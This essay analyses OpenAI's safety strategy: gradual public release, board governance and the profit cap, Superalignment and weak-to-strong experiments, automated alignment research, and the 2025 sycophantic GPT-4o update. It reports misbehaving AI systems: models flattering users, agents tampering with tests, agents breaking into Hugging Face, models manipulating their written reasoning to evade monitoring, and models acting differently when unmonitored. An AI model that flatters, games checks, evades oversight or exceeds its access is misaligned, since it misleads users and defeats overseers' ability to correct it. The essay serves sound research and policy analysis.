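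OpenAI almost didn't release ChatGPT. Greg Brockman told Forbes that nobody at the company had been "that enamored" of it. Altman and his colleagues shelved it in the autumn of 2022 to work on more specialised products. They returned to it in November, after those products had failed to catch on inside the company and image generators such as Stable Diffusion had set off an AI boom, according to the Forbes account that Willison (2025) quotes. Some employees worried that OpenAI was rushing out something unfinished. Altman went ahead both because he hoped to beat a competitor to market and because he wanted to see how ordinary people would use the technology.

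ChatGPT was a small technical step. Developers had been able to use GPT-3.5, the model behind it, since March 2022, and OpenAI had now put a version of that model on a web page that anyone could open. Public awareness still jumped, which is awkward for a policy of gradual transition because it means a developer can take small technical steps and still give society a shock. The Information (2026) reported that ChatGPT had nearly a billion weekly users by July 2026, seven months later than OpenAI had planned.

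### Google, Microsoft and the money

According to *Racing Dynamics*, Google declared a "code red" and rushed out its own chatbot, Bard, within three months. Bard made factual errors in its first public demonstration. Microsoft, which launched its Bing chatbot in the same period, had put billions of dollars into OpenAI, according to Fortune's *The inside story of ChatGPT*.

Spending has since far outgrown OpenAI's early expectations. In 2019 it estimated it would need to raise about $10 billion to build AGI, according to OpenAI's *Why our structure must evolve to advance our mission*. Quartz (2026) reported that OpenAI's infrastructure plans had reached roughly $600 billion by June 2026, and that the company had lost $38.5 billion in 2025 on revenue of $13.07 billion.

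One of the earliest careful criticisms of the release came from Helen Toner, a member of OpenAI's board who worked at CSET, a Georgetown University research centre. In October 2023, CSET published a paper she had written with two co-authors on how outsiders can judge whether a government or company means what it says. They recommended looking for costly signals, which are statements or actions that hurt the sender if it fails to follow through. They thought Anthropic had sent one by holding back its chatbot Claude until another company had released something similar, which showed that it wanted to avoid the "frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT appeared to have caused. Their main example of corner-cutting was Google, which had created a "green lane" to get products through its safety and ethics reviews faster.

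OpenAI had also tried to signal caution by publishing a detailed account of GPT-4's risks. Researchers thought well of it, but Toner and her co-authors judged that the release of ChatGPT a few months earlier had overshadowed it. They accepted that OpenAI had not intended this. OpenAI had presumably seen no need to test ChatGPT as thoroughly, because customers were already using the underlying model.

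### Did the release start a race?

The time between one system and the next depends on how hard companies compete and how much they can spend. Critics can argue that early release revealed an enormous market to rivals and investors, which sped up competition and left society less time to adjust, even though the policy was meant to provide that time. If they are right, early release undermines PACE.

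In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, published three months after ChatGPT came out, Altman listed "accelerating an unsafe race" among the harms that might lead OpenAI to change its deployment plans. Google was already hurrying to catch up by then. Altman didn't explain how OpenAI would recognise an unsafe race.

OpenAI's defenders can answer that the race had already begun. Dario Amodei said in a podcast interview, reported by NDTV, that Anthropic had an early version of Claude before ChatGPT appeared. Altman was trying to get ahead of a competitor, and that competitor's chatbot would probably have set off much the same reaction. Withholding ChatGPT would not have stopped the research either. OpenAI already had GPT-4, so the public would have known less about the progress being made, and the Senate might not have held its hearing in May 2023.

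If OpenAI had not released ChatGPT, another company would probably have released a popular chatbot soon afterward. Anthropic's experience supports this, since it held back its own chatbot and the race started anyway. Amodei said that his company lost its lead in the market by waiting. But every developer can use the same argument to excuse its own release, and those releases together make up the race.

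A company can also inform the public about a model without releasing it. *The Deferral Trap* describes how, in April 2026, Anthropic published a 244-page account of Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had decided not to release to the public. Anthropic gave selected technology partners access so that they could strengthen their defences first. A legislator could learn a good deal from such a document without any company having to launch a rival product the following month. But fewer people would have read 244 pages about GPT-3.5 than tried ChatGPT, and rivals can read such documents too.

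Several kinds of evidence would help to separate the two accounts:

| Evidence | If the release caused the race | If the race was coming anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Rivals' product plans from before 30 November 2022 | No public chatbot planned for the next year or so | Launches already scheduled |
| Budgets for chips and training | Large increases that executives approved in response to ChatGPT | Increases they had already approved |
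| Safety reviews | Reviews became shorter after the release | Reviews were already getting shorter |
| Training of later models | Companies moved the dates forward | Companies kept to their earlier dates |

Google's green lane is evidence for the objection on safety reviews, but Claude's existence is some evidence against it on product plans. The answers to the remaining questions are mostly in company files. The shift in forecasts that Scott Alexander cited can't settle the question, because forecasters may have been reacting to how far AI had already come, whether or not any release had sped it up.

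The release of ChatGPT probably led rivals to launch their chatbots some months earlier and made at least one large company less careful. It may also have brought dangerous systems forward by years, but that depends mainly on how much of the investment that followed would have happened anyway, which nobody outside the companies can say.

### What the board knew

OpenAI's nonprofit board, which was supposed to make sure that such decisions served humanity, took no part in the decision to release ChatGPT. Bloomberg (2024) reported that Toner said in a 2024 podcast, "We learned about ChatGPT on Twitter." She repeated the account in a video deposition that lawyers played at a 2026 trial, according to the Daily Journal. *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope* reports that Tasha McCauley, another director at the time, also testified that Altman had not told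 the board about the decision.

OpenAI's management may innocently not have thought to tell the board, because it expected at most 100,000 people to try a new web page for an eight-month-old model. But a board that hears only about the launches management considers important can't catch the ones management has misjudged. OpenAI itself argues for learning from real use on the grounds that such misjudgements are common.

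Toner also made the more serious allegation that Altman had several times given directors inaccurate information about the company's formal safety processes, so they couldn't tell how well those processes worked. According to Fortune (2024), she said the board dismissed him in November 2023 because it had lost trust in him, and that a frightening technical advance played no part. She said Altman had tried to push her off the board after her paper appeared, but that the directors were already seriously discussing removing him.

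Employees threatened to quit, Altman returned within days, and Toner and other directors left. The board had the legal power to remove Altman, who decided on releases, but it couldn't keep him out once the staff sided with him.

### The profit cap and the restructuring

In his 2023 essay, Altman relied on a cap on investors' returns and control by the nonprofit as safeguards against commercial pressure. The first investors could receive at most 100 times what they had put in, and the nonprofit would get anything above that. An investor who already expected to reach the cap had nothing to gain from a reckless release that might make the company ten times more valuable, but below the cap, investors had the same reasons to hurry as any other shareholders.

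OpenAI was loosening this safeguard before abolishing it. The Economist reported in 2023 that the cap would rise by 20% a year from 2025. If those increases compounded, the cap would pass 600 times the original investment within ten years.

The restructuring of 28 October 2025 removed the cap. All shareholders now own ordinary stock that rises with the company's value, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. At the time, the nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, held 26%, Microsoft held about 27%, and employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. The Foundation will receive more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years.

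Bret Taylor, who chairs OpenAI's board, defended the change in *Built to benefit everyone* (2025), arguing that the nonprofit would now have large resources before AGI arrives. He announced that it would first commit $25 billion to health and to technical work on AI resilience. That money would help with societal adaptation, and under the old arrangement the nonprofit might have received nothing until investors had reached their caps. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, replied that most of OpenAI's potential earnings lie in futures where its profits are gigantic, and that the nonprofit had been entitled to most of those profits. For safety, the investors' motives matter more than the division of the money, because investors now gain from the extreme outcomes that the cap had made worthless to them.

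The nonprofit kept control of the company, at least formally. The Foundation appoints every director and can replace them at any time, and its Safety and Security Committee oversees safety practices throughout OpenAI. Obsolete's *Four Predictions About OpenAI's Plans To Retain Nonprofit Control* points out that nonprofit control makes it easier for directors to justify a decision that is good for safety but bad for profits. After the vote to dismiss Altman, an OpenAI executive reportedly told Toner that she had violated her duties, although her legal duty was to humanity, not shareholders.

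Seven of the OpenAI Foundation's eight directors, including Altman, also took seats on the company's board. The eighth, Zico Kolter, chairs the safety committee and attends the company's board as a non-voting observer. OpenAI planned to have a second director serve only on the Foundation's board within a year, and defended the overlap as a way to avoid fragmented governance. The overlap also means that if the Foundation ever has to overrule the company, most of its directors will be overruling a board they sit on.

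Elon Musk sued OpenAI over its move away from its nonprofit origins. Fortune (2026) reported that a jury rejected his claims in May 2026 because he had filed them too late. The jury therefore never ruled on whether the company had broken its original promises.

### The planned share listing

OpenAI announced in June 2026 that it had confidentially filed for a stock market listing. It said the listing might take a while because some of its plans were "likely easier as a private company", according to Fox Business' *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*. By December it expected to list in the first half of 2027. Investors had shown less interest than it hoped, and it was trying to raise up to $20 billion privately at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, down from the $30 billion at $1.4 trillion or more it sought in September, according to EconoTimes'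 *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026).

Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut*, relays reports that OpenAI's revenue was running at about $50 billion a year, no higher than two months earlier and about 20% below the company's expectations. OpenAI also expected to burn $45 billion in 2026, although a source told Forlini that it had $130 billion on its balance sheet. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Wants Workers Focused on Revenue Growth Ahead of IPO* (2026) reports that OpenAI now wants staff to put short-term revenue ahead of attracting more users.

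A stock market listing would force OpenAI to publish its accounts, which would help outsiders see how commercial pressure affects its decisions, but it would probably also increase that pressure. The policy writer Dean Ball, quoted in Willison (2026), explained that delay is expensive because a developer has only a few months after releasing a model to earn good margins on it before competitors catch up, and every week of waiting shortens that period.

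### A convenient belief

A company that sells access to AI wants to release early and often, reach as many people as possible, and raise money for the next model. OpenAI's theory of safety justifies nearly all of this. Critics can argue that commercial interests shaped the theory without accusing anyone of lying, because people are less critical of conclusions they welcome, and employees who stop believing in the theory have a reason to leave. OpenAI's confidence in its policy is therefore weak evidence that the policy is right.

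OpenAI's financial interest in gradual release isn't evidence that the policy is wrong. Smoke alarm makers profit from the true belief that their products save lives. GPT-3's customers did reveal kinds of misuse that OpenAI's experts had not prepared for. OpenAI also adopted gradual release with GPT-2, before it had a product to sell.

The most informative cases are those where OpenAI's theory of how to reach AGI safely conflicts with its commercial interests. OpenAI held GPT-4 back for safety work when it could have sold the model sooner, which counts in its favour. But it gave up its profit cap when it wanted to raise more capital.

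Competition has weakened Anthropic's restraint too. In February 2026 it limited its promise to delay a potentially catastrophic model to cases where it believes it has a significant lead, according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026). With its revenue below plan and a stock market listing ahead, OpenAI would now lose a lot by holding back a finished model. Under the standard that Toner and her co-authors proposed, such a delay would therefore be unusually good evidence that OpenAI means what it says about safety.

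## Automated alignment research as the second half of the plan

Public release was always only half of OpenAI's plan. Someone who asks ChatGPT for a recipe can tell when the answer is bad, and OpenAI can learn from the complaint. But people can't complain about faults they can't see. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical superhuman assistant that writes a million lines of extremely complicated code. Its users could not reliably judge whether the code did what they had asked, whether it was safe to run, or whether the assistant was answering their questions about it honestly. Having more users would not help. VISIBILITY, the assumption that failures are noticeable, therefore weakens as AI improves. OpenAI has long intended to deal with this by having AI systems check other AI systems, and then do much of the research on how to align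 their successors.

### The plan of August 2022

OpenAI published this half of the plan as *Our approach to alignment research* (2022), three months before ChatGPT came out. Its first author, Jan Leike, worked on human feedback and related methods at DeepMind for four years before joining OpenAI in early 2021 (Filan, 2023, *Superalignment with Jan Leike*). He and two colleagues wrote that nobody knew of an alignment method that would keep working however capable AI became, and that finding one was probably very difficult. They proposed aligning a system just capable enough to do alignment research faster and better than people. Leike called this "a more modest goal" in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*.

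The plan started from human feedback, the method behind InstructGPT. People preferred InstructGPT to an ordinary language model 100 times its size, and the extra training took less than 2% of the computation used for GPT-3, plus about 20,000 hours of human work. Public release helped OpenAI learn that some customers found InstructGPT much less creative than the original model, a difference the company had not noticed from public benchmarks. But OpenAI acknowledged that aligning a commercial product was much easier than aligning AGI, because people could still supervise most of what customers asked for.

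Human feedback works only while people can tell good answers from bad ones. Once they can't, training may teach a model to tell its evaluators what they want to hear. OpenAI therefore wanted to train models that help people evaluate other models. For example, someone who hasn't read a book can check a summary of it against a model's summaries of each chapter. OpenAI also trained a model to criticise summaries, and people who saw its comments found 50% more flaws on average, even in summaries that people had deliberately made plausible but wrong. This increase doesn't show how many flaws they still missed. A reader who finds 6 of a summary's 20 flaws with help, rather than 4 alone, has found 50% more but still misses 14.

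Finally, AI systems would do the alignment research themselves, and people would spend more and more of their time reviewing it. OpenAI hoped to hand over almost all of the mental labour. This depended on its belief that judging alignment research is substantially easier than producing it. OpenAI also expected that a fairly narrow system with human-level ability in the relevant fields would be enough, and that it would be easier to align than a general one. Language models seemed suitable because they had been trained on a great deal of text about human values and did not pursue goals of their own by default.

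Leike saw the main drawback before the plan appeared. In a March 2022 post, he called the first useful helper an "alignment MVP", after the startup term "minimum viable product". *Thoughts on the OpenAI alignment plan* quotes his warning that a very similar system might speed up AI progress more than alignment progress. Alignment researchers spend most of their time on work similar to that of other machine-learning researchers, so by the time a system can contribute significantly to alignment, it may already be automating the rest of the field.

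### Superalignment

In July 2023, OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a team to pursue the plan. The team included Leike and Ilya Sutskever, who was a co-founder of OpenAI and its chief scientist. It would try to solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence within four years, using "20% of the compute we've secured to date". OpenAI wrote that it had no way to control a potentially superintelligent AI and that its current techniques would not scale to one.

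The team's goal was to build a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher". OpenAI would then use vast amounts of computing power to scale up that researcher's work and align stronger systems step by step. Before trusting the system, the team would have to train it with help from AI evaluators and study how the training carried over to tasks that nobody could check. The team would also have to run automated searches for bad behaviour and for signs of trouble in the model's internal workings. Then it would deliberately train misaligned models to find out whether its tests caught them.

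Planting known faults is a good way to evaluate a test because researchers know the right answer in advance. But a model that researchers deliberately misaligned may be easier to catch than one that became misaligned by accident.

OpenAI required any solution to come with evidence that would convince other machine-learning and safety researchers. Its four-year deadline is July 2027. In September 2026, Pachocki wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer.

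### The weak-to-strong experiment

The team's best-known result came in December 2023. Nobody could yet study people supervising a superhuman system, so Burns and colleagues used a weak model in place of the people and a strong one in place of the superintelligence. They compared three models on each task:

1. The weak teacher: a small model that they trained on correct answers.
2. The strong student: a much larger model that they trained only on the teacher's answers, mistakes included.
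3. The ceiling: the same large model, which they trained on correct answers to find out how well it could do.

If the student merely copied its teacher, it would do no better than the teacher. The researchers hoped it would do better because a large model already knows a lot about the task, so the teacher only has to show it which task to perform. They measured success by the share of the possible improvement that the student achieved:

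performance gap recovered = (student − weak teacher) / (ceiling − weak teacher)

Suppose the teacher gets 60% of questions right, the student 84% and the ceiling 90%. The student has recovered (84 − 60) / (90 − 60) = 24 / 30 = 0.8 of the gap. A score of 0 means the student did no better than its teacher, and a score of 1 means it reached the ceiling despite the bad teaching.

| Task | Gap recovered by simple training | What helped |
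|---|---|---|
| 22 sets of language questions | About half, typically, when a GPT-2-level model taught GPT-4 | Rewarding the student's confidence in its own answers: nearly 80% |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest teachers; sometimes above 40% when teacher and student were close in size | Training through a series of intermediate models |
| Predicting which chatbot answers people prefer | About 10%, and almost never above 20% | Extra training on the text of the conversations: 10 to 20 points more |

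The student models almost always outperformed their teacher models, which was not obvious beforehand. But they did worst at predicting people's preferences, the task closest to how OpenAI aligned ChatGPT. The researchers concluded that human feedback alone would probably work poorly on superhuman models.

The confidence method also helps for a reason that may not apply to values. It encourages the student model to keep its own answer when that answer differs from the teacher's, which is desirable when the student is better at chess or science. But if they differ on what goals the system should have, a student that confidently overrides its teacher is the outcome people fear.

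In the chess experiment, a small model taught a slightly larger one, which taught a larger one still, and so on up to the largest. This worked better than having the small model teach the largest directly, as one would expect if OpenAI's case for a gradual transition is right. In early tests, however, the same procedure helped only slightly with the language questions and not at all with people's preferences.

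Burns and colleagues gave two reasons why even these results might be too hopeful. Future models will probably be very good at predicting what people would say, so they may copy human mistakes more easily than GPT-4 copied a small model's mistakes. GPT-4's training data also included plenty of human-level work on similar questions, whereas a superhuman model's most important knowledge may never have appeared in its training data. In addition, the score can't be calculated for a system that nobody can check, because the calculation requires correct answers, which won't be available.

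### What followed

Later theory explained some of these results. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives upper and lower bounds on the student's errors and traces them mainly to the weak teacher and the student's training objective. The teacher has to do well on new examples, and its confidence has to match how often it is right. The student must not train for so long that it absorbs the teacher's mistakes. Burns and colleagues had already seen this in students much stronger than their teachers, whose accuracy often rose and then fell during the first pass through the training data. The 2025 paper also proves that, under certain assumptions, a student can beat its teacher by at least as much as the two disagree.

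If the teacher's quality is the main limit, this is discouraging for a plan that relies on human teachers, because people won't improve as fast as their students. The remaining option is to give the teachers AI assistance, as OpenAI proposed in 2022. Developers have since done a lot of this. Pachocki writes that when training rewards a model for following written principles, another AI usually grades it.

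OpenAI came to rely mainly on reading the reasoning that models write out as they work to check the results. Pachocki says this is becoming less dependable, partly because models are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning and partly because they can do more without writing any. He also says researchers have no satisfactory theory of how training carries over to new situations and probably won't have one soon without help from more powerful AI. In 2023 Burns and colleagues said that trusting their methods would require understanding when and why the methods work, an understanding researchers still don't have.

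### The end of the team and the dispute over compute

The Superalignment team lasted ten months. Sutskever voted to dismiss Altman in November 2023, never returned to work, and left OpenAI in May 2024. Leike resigned the same week, and OpenAI disbanded the team of about 25 and moved its remaining members to other groups (Kahn, 2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*).

Leike gave his reasons in public, writing that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled to get enough computing power for crucial research. Six people who knew the team's work told Kahn that it never received close to 20%. It got far less in OpenAI's quarterly budgets, and senior managers routinely turned down its requests for more between budgets. Five of his sources said the problem got worse after the fight over Altman's dismissal, and one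 said the team had faced it from the start. They also said that when Sutskever stopped working, the team lost the only member with enough influence to argue for its share.

In their reply, Altman and Greg Brockman thanked Leike and said OpenAI had to keep strengthening its safety work to match the stakes of each new model. They called for a "very tight feedback loop" and rigorous testing. Kahn took this to mean that OpenAI would focus more on testing the models it was developing and less on theories about how to make future ones safe. On that reading, OpenAI would rely more on experience, the half of the plan it already had.

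Holmes reports in *Why OpenAI's Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea* that OpenAI also said it had moved the researchers into its wider research organisation. If safety and capability research are as intertwined as Altman believes, alignment researchers should work beside the people who build the models. But a separate team can tell when it isn't getting what the company promised, and that is much harder to measure once its members have joined other groups.

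That summer, five U.S. senators asked in their *Letter to OpenAI* (2024) whether the company would honour its promise of "20 percent of its computing resources". Jason Kwon, then OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that it would keep the promise over several years, according to NDTV's *OpenAI says dedicated to safety in letter to US lawmakers*. OpenAI added in its letter that it had always meant the commitment to cover safety work across the company, not just one team.

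The July 2023 announcement gives OpenAI some support, because in it the company promised the computing power for "solving the problem of superintelligence alignment" and said that many teams would contribute. But OpenAI introduced the new team and the 20% in the same sentence, as parts of one effort. Superintelligence alignment is also a much narrower purpose than safety, which could include stopping ChatGPT from giving bad medical advice. Even if OpenAI technically kept its promise, it turned down requests from the team it had called its "chief basic research bet" on the problem.

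The promise was also smaller than it sounded, because it covered only the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. Suppose that was 100 units. OpenAI then owed alignment 20 units over four years, or 5 a year if spread evenly. If it used 500 units in 2026, it could meet that year's share by giving alignment 1% of them. One of Kahn's sources said that nobody had told the team how to calculate the 20%, and that OpenAI might have left most of it until the fourth year. On that reading, nobody could show before 2027 that OpenAI had broken its promise.

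### The research intern

In October 2025 OpenAI set new targets of building an automated research intern by September 2026 and an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The Superalignment team had wanted to build an automated alignment researcher. The new goal made the drawback Leike had described in 2022 part of the plan, because it was a system for AI research in general, which OpenAI says can also work on alignment.

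OpenAI's wording in June 2026 was more cautious. Altman and Pachocki wrote that by March 2028 AI systems might do "a significant fraction" of the company's research "in tandem with our own researchers". They said that fully automating everything would be unfulfilling and dangerous, but that OpenAI would need AI's help to make enough progress on alignment. OpenAI could meet this version of the goal if agents wrote most of the code while people made every important decision, whereas in 2022 it had hoped that AI would do nearly all the thinking.

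In September 2026 OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it had built the intern. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It gives unusually detailed figures for a company's internal use of AI:

| Measure | What OpenAI found | Why it is hard to interpret |
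|---|---|---|
| Agents' running time | 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday in mid-August | It counts hours, whether or not the work was useful |
| Use by each researcher | More than $600 a day at the median and $7,000 at the 90th percentile | These are the prices OpenAI charges customers, not its own costs |
| Experiments | More per active experimenter than at any time since January 2025 | OpenAI's computing power also grew |
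| Success at tasks | Generally rose from January to July | An AI judged success, and only where the outcome was clear |
| Human help | People intervened in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours | It doesn't show how much the help mattered |

The first figure measures the agents' running time, but newspapers can easily mistake it for output. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026), for example, describes it as three days of research output. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* calculates it as 24.8 hours of agent time for each eight-hour human day, with many agents running at once. An agent that spends all night on a bad idea adds as much to the total as one that spends the night making a discovery. The growth is still striking, because until June the agents' total running time was less than the researchers' total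 working time.

Agents wrote code, dealt with technical problems and monitored training runs. One internal team stopped holding its help sessions because so few researchers came. People still did nearly all the high-level planning. OpenAI warned that research as a whole would probably speed up less than these figures suggest, because the tasks hardest to automate would hold it back.

OpenAI also admitted that it does not yet know how to safely reach full recursive self-improvement and can't assume alignment will keep pace with capability. It said the possible benefits of automated research were not in themselves a reason to pursue rapid self-improvement. It had paused some training that summer after its agents broke into Hugging Face.

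### How the halves fit together

The two halves of the plan help each other in some ways. Customers pay for the chips that the research needs. OpenAI's *The work now within reach* uses the company's own researchers' agents as an example of why customers will find more work worth paying for. The two halves also fit together better than they did when Leike wrote the plan, because customers now test much the same kind of system that OpenAI uses in its laboratory. In 2022 they could teach OpenAI about a model that answered questions, which was only loosely related to an automated researcher. In 2026 a programmer who catches a coding agent tampering with its tests has found a fault that could also ruin an alignment experiment.

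Users can report that a model lied, but they can't supply the methods for training one that doesn't. Pachocki points out that human feedback and the monitoring of written reasoning came out of general AI research, and he wants increasingly automated research to produce more such ideas.

Gradual release is supposed to give people enough time between systems to learn and prepare, but automated research shortens that time. Whether this is a good trade depends on how much of the extra speed goes to alignment.

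Suppose superintelligence is three years away at the present speed of research and solving alignment would take six. If AI makes all research three times as fast, superintelligence arrives after one year and alignment is solved after two. That is still too late, and parliaments, schools and hospitals have lost two of the three years they had to adapt. For alignment to be solved in time, AI must speed up alignment research at least twice as much as capability research. If it makes capability research twice as fast, for example, it must make alignment research at least four times as fast.

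The September figures don't show whether anything like this is happening, because OpenAI sorted its agents' work by stage of research, such as designing experiments or writing code, and not by whether it served alignment or capability. There is some reason to expect capability to benefit more. According to Pachocki, current training methods improve abilities that are easy to measure faster than those that aren't, and it is easier to measure how well a system programs than whether it will stay honest when nobody is checking.

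Automation also makes the old dispute over computing power more important. In 2023, alignment researchers needed chips to run experiments. Now chips also run the agents that do the research, so a team with ten times the computing power can run ten times as many agents. A developer that gives alignment 5% of its chips is in effect deciding what share of its automated staff will work on it. A new commitment would be much more valuable than the 2023 promise if OpenAI specified a share of its current computing power and published how much it had used.

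The second half of the plan also happens out of public view, which weakens EXPOSURE, the assumption that the public encounters systems close to the strongest in existence. Customers don't see the experiments that agents design inside OpenAI. OpenAI's report partly remedies this, and the company says the law should require developers to publish such measurements. Legislators can learn from these figures that research is speeding up. But the case for public release was that people understand a system much better once they have used it, and nobody outside the company can use its research organisation.

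Kahn finds Pachocki's position circular because its remedy for the dangers of powerful AI is to build more powerful AI. This criticism is only partly fair. Pachocki's strongest reason for continuing to train smarter models quickly is that the world will need them to defend against dangerous AI that other people build, and that reason holds if those people won't stop. The argument for building them to help with alignment is much less persuasive, because the developer has to show that a more dangerous model's help will outweigh the danger it adds.

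### Whether anyone can trust the helper

Before people can rely on an AI's alignment research, they need to know that the AI is not misaligned itself, and finding that out is the problem they want it to solve. OpenAI raised this bootstrapping objection to its own plan in 2022, writing that the least capable models that can help with alignment might already be too dangerous unless they were properly aligned. If so, developers wouldn't get much help from them.

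The best reply is that people can check work without trusting whoever did it. A mathematician can verify a proof from a known liar. If an agent reports that a safety test has a flaw, researchers can try to reproduce it. If the agent invents a training method, they can test it by training a small model. A helper of roughly human ability should also be easier to supervise than a superintelligence, and people can ask a second model to look for mistakes in the first one's work.

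This works well where a result has a clear test, but the most important questions in alignment often don't have one. Researchers want to know how a stronger system will behave when it detects no monitoring, but they can't observe a system that doesn't exist yet. A sound method and a flawed one might give identical results on every model available for testing. Even without any intent to deceive, an AI assistant trained on reviewers' approval may have learned to write convincing papers rather than correct ones. A second model with similar training may approve those papers too. OpenAI warned in 2022 that AI assistance could amplify the assistant's subtle biases.

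People also have limited time to check the work. If a researcher spends half of each workday reviewing 24.8 hours of agent work, each of those hours gets just under ten minutes of review. If the agents' running time grows tenfold, each hour gets about a minute. At some point people have to rely on AI for the reviewing as well, which again raises the question of whether they can trust it.

So the objection is much stronger against handing over judgement than against handing over labour, which is mostly what OpenAI was still doing in mid-2026. A misaligned agent that fixes bugs can do serious damage, but people still decide which ideas to pursue and whether a result is good enough to act on. As Kahn describes it, the automated researcher that OpenAI wants by March 2028 would set its own research questions, and people would then depend on its judgement about what matters.

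In the 2022 reply, OpenAI expected the helper to be a fairly narrow system that didn't act on its own or need unrestricted internet access. That expectation has aged badly. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's newest model when it announced the research intern, is a general-purpose system that can work as an agent, and it is the first model the company has rated a critical cybersecurity risk. The ability to do useful research arrived together with the ability to break into computers. Developers can no longer count on getting a useful helper before a dangerous one, though a safe helper may still be possible.

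OpenAI's remaining answer is to proceed in small steps, with each system helping to align one that is only slightly stronger. The chess experiment gives this approach some support, but the experiment on people's preferences gives it none. The risk of failure also accumulates with each step. If each of ten generations has a 95% chance of passing on the right aims to the next, the chance that all ten succeed is only about 60%, unless people notice and repair failures along the way. The plan therefore depends on their being able to do so.

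Pachocki proposes that developers write a new safety case for each more capable system and keep people involved throughout. This could avoid circular reasoning, because people would use evidence from outside each AI helper's own work to decide whether to trust it. They would need time to gather and debate that evidence before training the next system, but the agents they were studying would have made that system quicker to build.

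## What OpenAI learned from failures among its users

The best reason to expect a developer to learn from public release is that customers can have far more conversations with a model than any laboratory could arrange, even though they can't design an alignment method.

Suppose a model fails badly in one conversation out of 10,000, and the company that made it tests it on 5,000 conversations before release. The chance that all of them go well is 0.9999 to the power of 5,000, or about 61%. The company would need about 30,000 test conversations to have a 95% chance of seeing the failure at least once. After release, a million conversations a day would produce about 100 failures a day, enough for researchers to compare them and look for a common cause.

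But in each of those cases, the model has also failed someone, and this way of learning is no use for failures that must never happen. The calculation also assumes that somebody recognises the failures. If only one affected user in 100 complains, the company gets one complaint a day among a million conversations. So a large audience helps only if people can notice failures and repair the damage. In 2025, ChatGPT's users ran into two failures that tested both assumptions.

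### The flattering update

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and made it sycophantic, meaning it told people what they wanted to hear. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The problem arose in reinforcement learning, where OpenAI grades a model's answers with several weighted reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users. The April update combined changes meant to make better use of feedback, memory and recent data. One added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Each change had looked like an improvement when OpenAI tested it alone, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

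A made-up example shows how this can happen. Suppose an honest answer scores 8 on the main signal and 5 on users' approval, while a flattering one scores 6 and 9. If the main signal has 80% of the weight, the honest answer gets the higher combined score, 7.4 to 6.6. If the two signals have equal weight, the flattering answer does, 7.5 to 6.5, and training makes the model more flattering.

OpenAI had several chances to catch the problem before release. The new version generally did well on automated tests, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, though some were more concerned about its tone and style. None of the tests that OpenAI required before a release measured sycophancy, even though the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave, explicitly discourages it and staff had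 been discussing the risk for a while. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users.

OpenAI relied on favourable numbers despite a few experts' unease, and later said that this was "the wrong call".

The release began on Thursday 24 April and was complete the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

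Five days from the start of the release to the end of the rollback is fast for a product of that size. OpenAI was also unusually frank about its mistakes. The programmer Simon Willison (2025), who had found OpenAI's first explanation thin, was delighted with the second and compared it to a good report on a computer outage.

The episode supports the arithmetic less than it might seem, because this failure wasn't rare. A model that habitually flatters people will flatter them many times in 5,000 test conversations, and the expert testers had already noticed something odd. OpenAI needed a way to measure flattery and could have built one before the release.

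Users' approval also misled OpenAI twice. In training, it rewarded agreeable answers, and in the trial, it made the resulting model look like an improvement. Someone who enjoys being told that a bad business idea is brilliant has no reason to press thumbs-down. OpenAI didn't explain in detail why the full release revealed a problem the trial had missed. One likely reason is that people in a trial rate answers separately and can't compare what they've seen, whereas the hundreds of millions of users in a full release include critics who can.

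After the rollback, OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and an unhealthy personality as reasons to block a launch, even when its metrics look good. It began adding sycophancy tests to its release process and planned to run an extra trial in some cases with users who volunteer to give direct feedback. It also said it would give more weight to hands-on testing, and much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction than to their immediate reactions.

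OpenAI learned that people had begun to ask ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which the company had seen much less of a year before. It could hardly have discovered this in a laboratory. As with the misuse of GPT-3, the company revised its idea of what its product was for after seeing how people used it.

### Users in distress

The rollback removed the April update and returned users to an earlier GPT-4o, but some of them were in trouble for reasons a rollback couldn't fix. That summer, Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* examined sycophancy in response to a New York Times article by Kashmir Hill about people whose conversations with a chatbot had sent them "spiraling".

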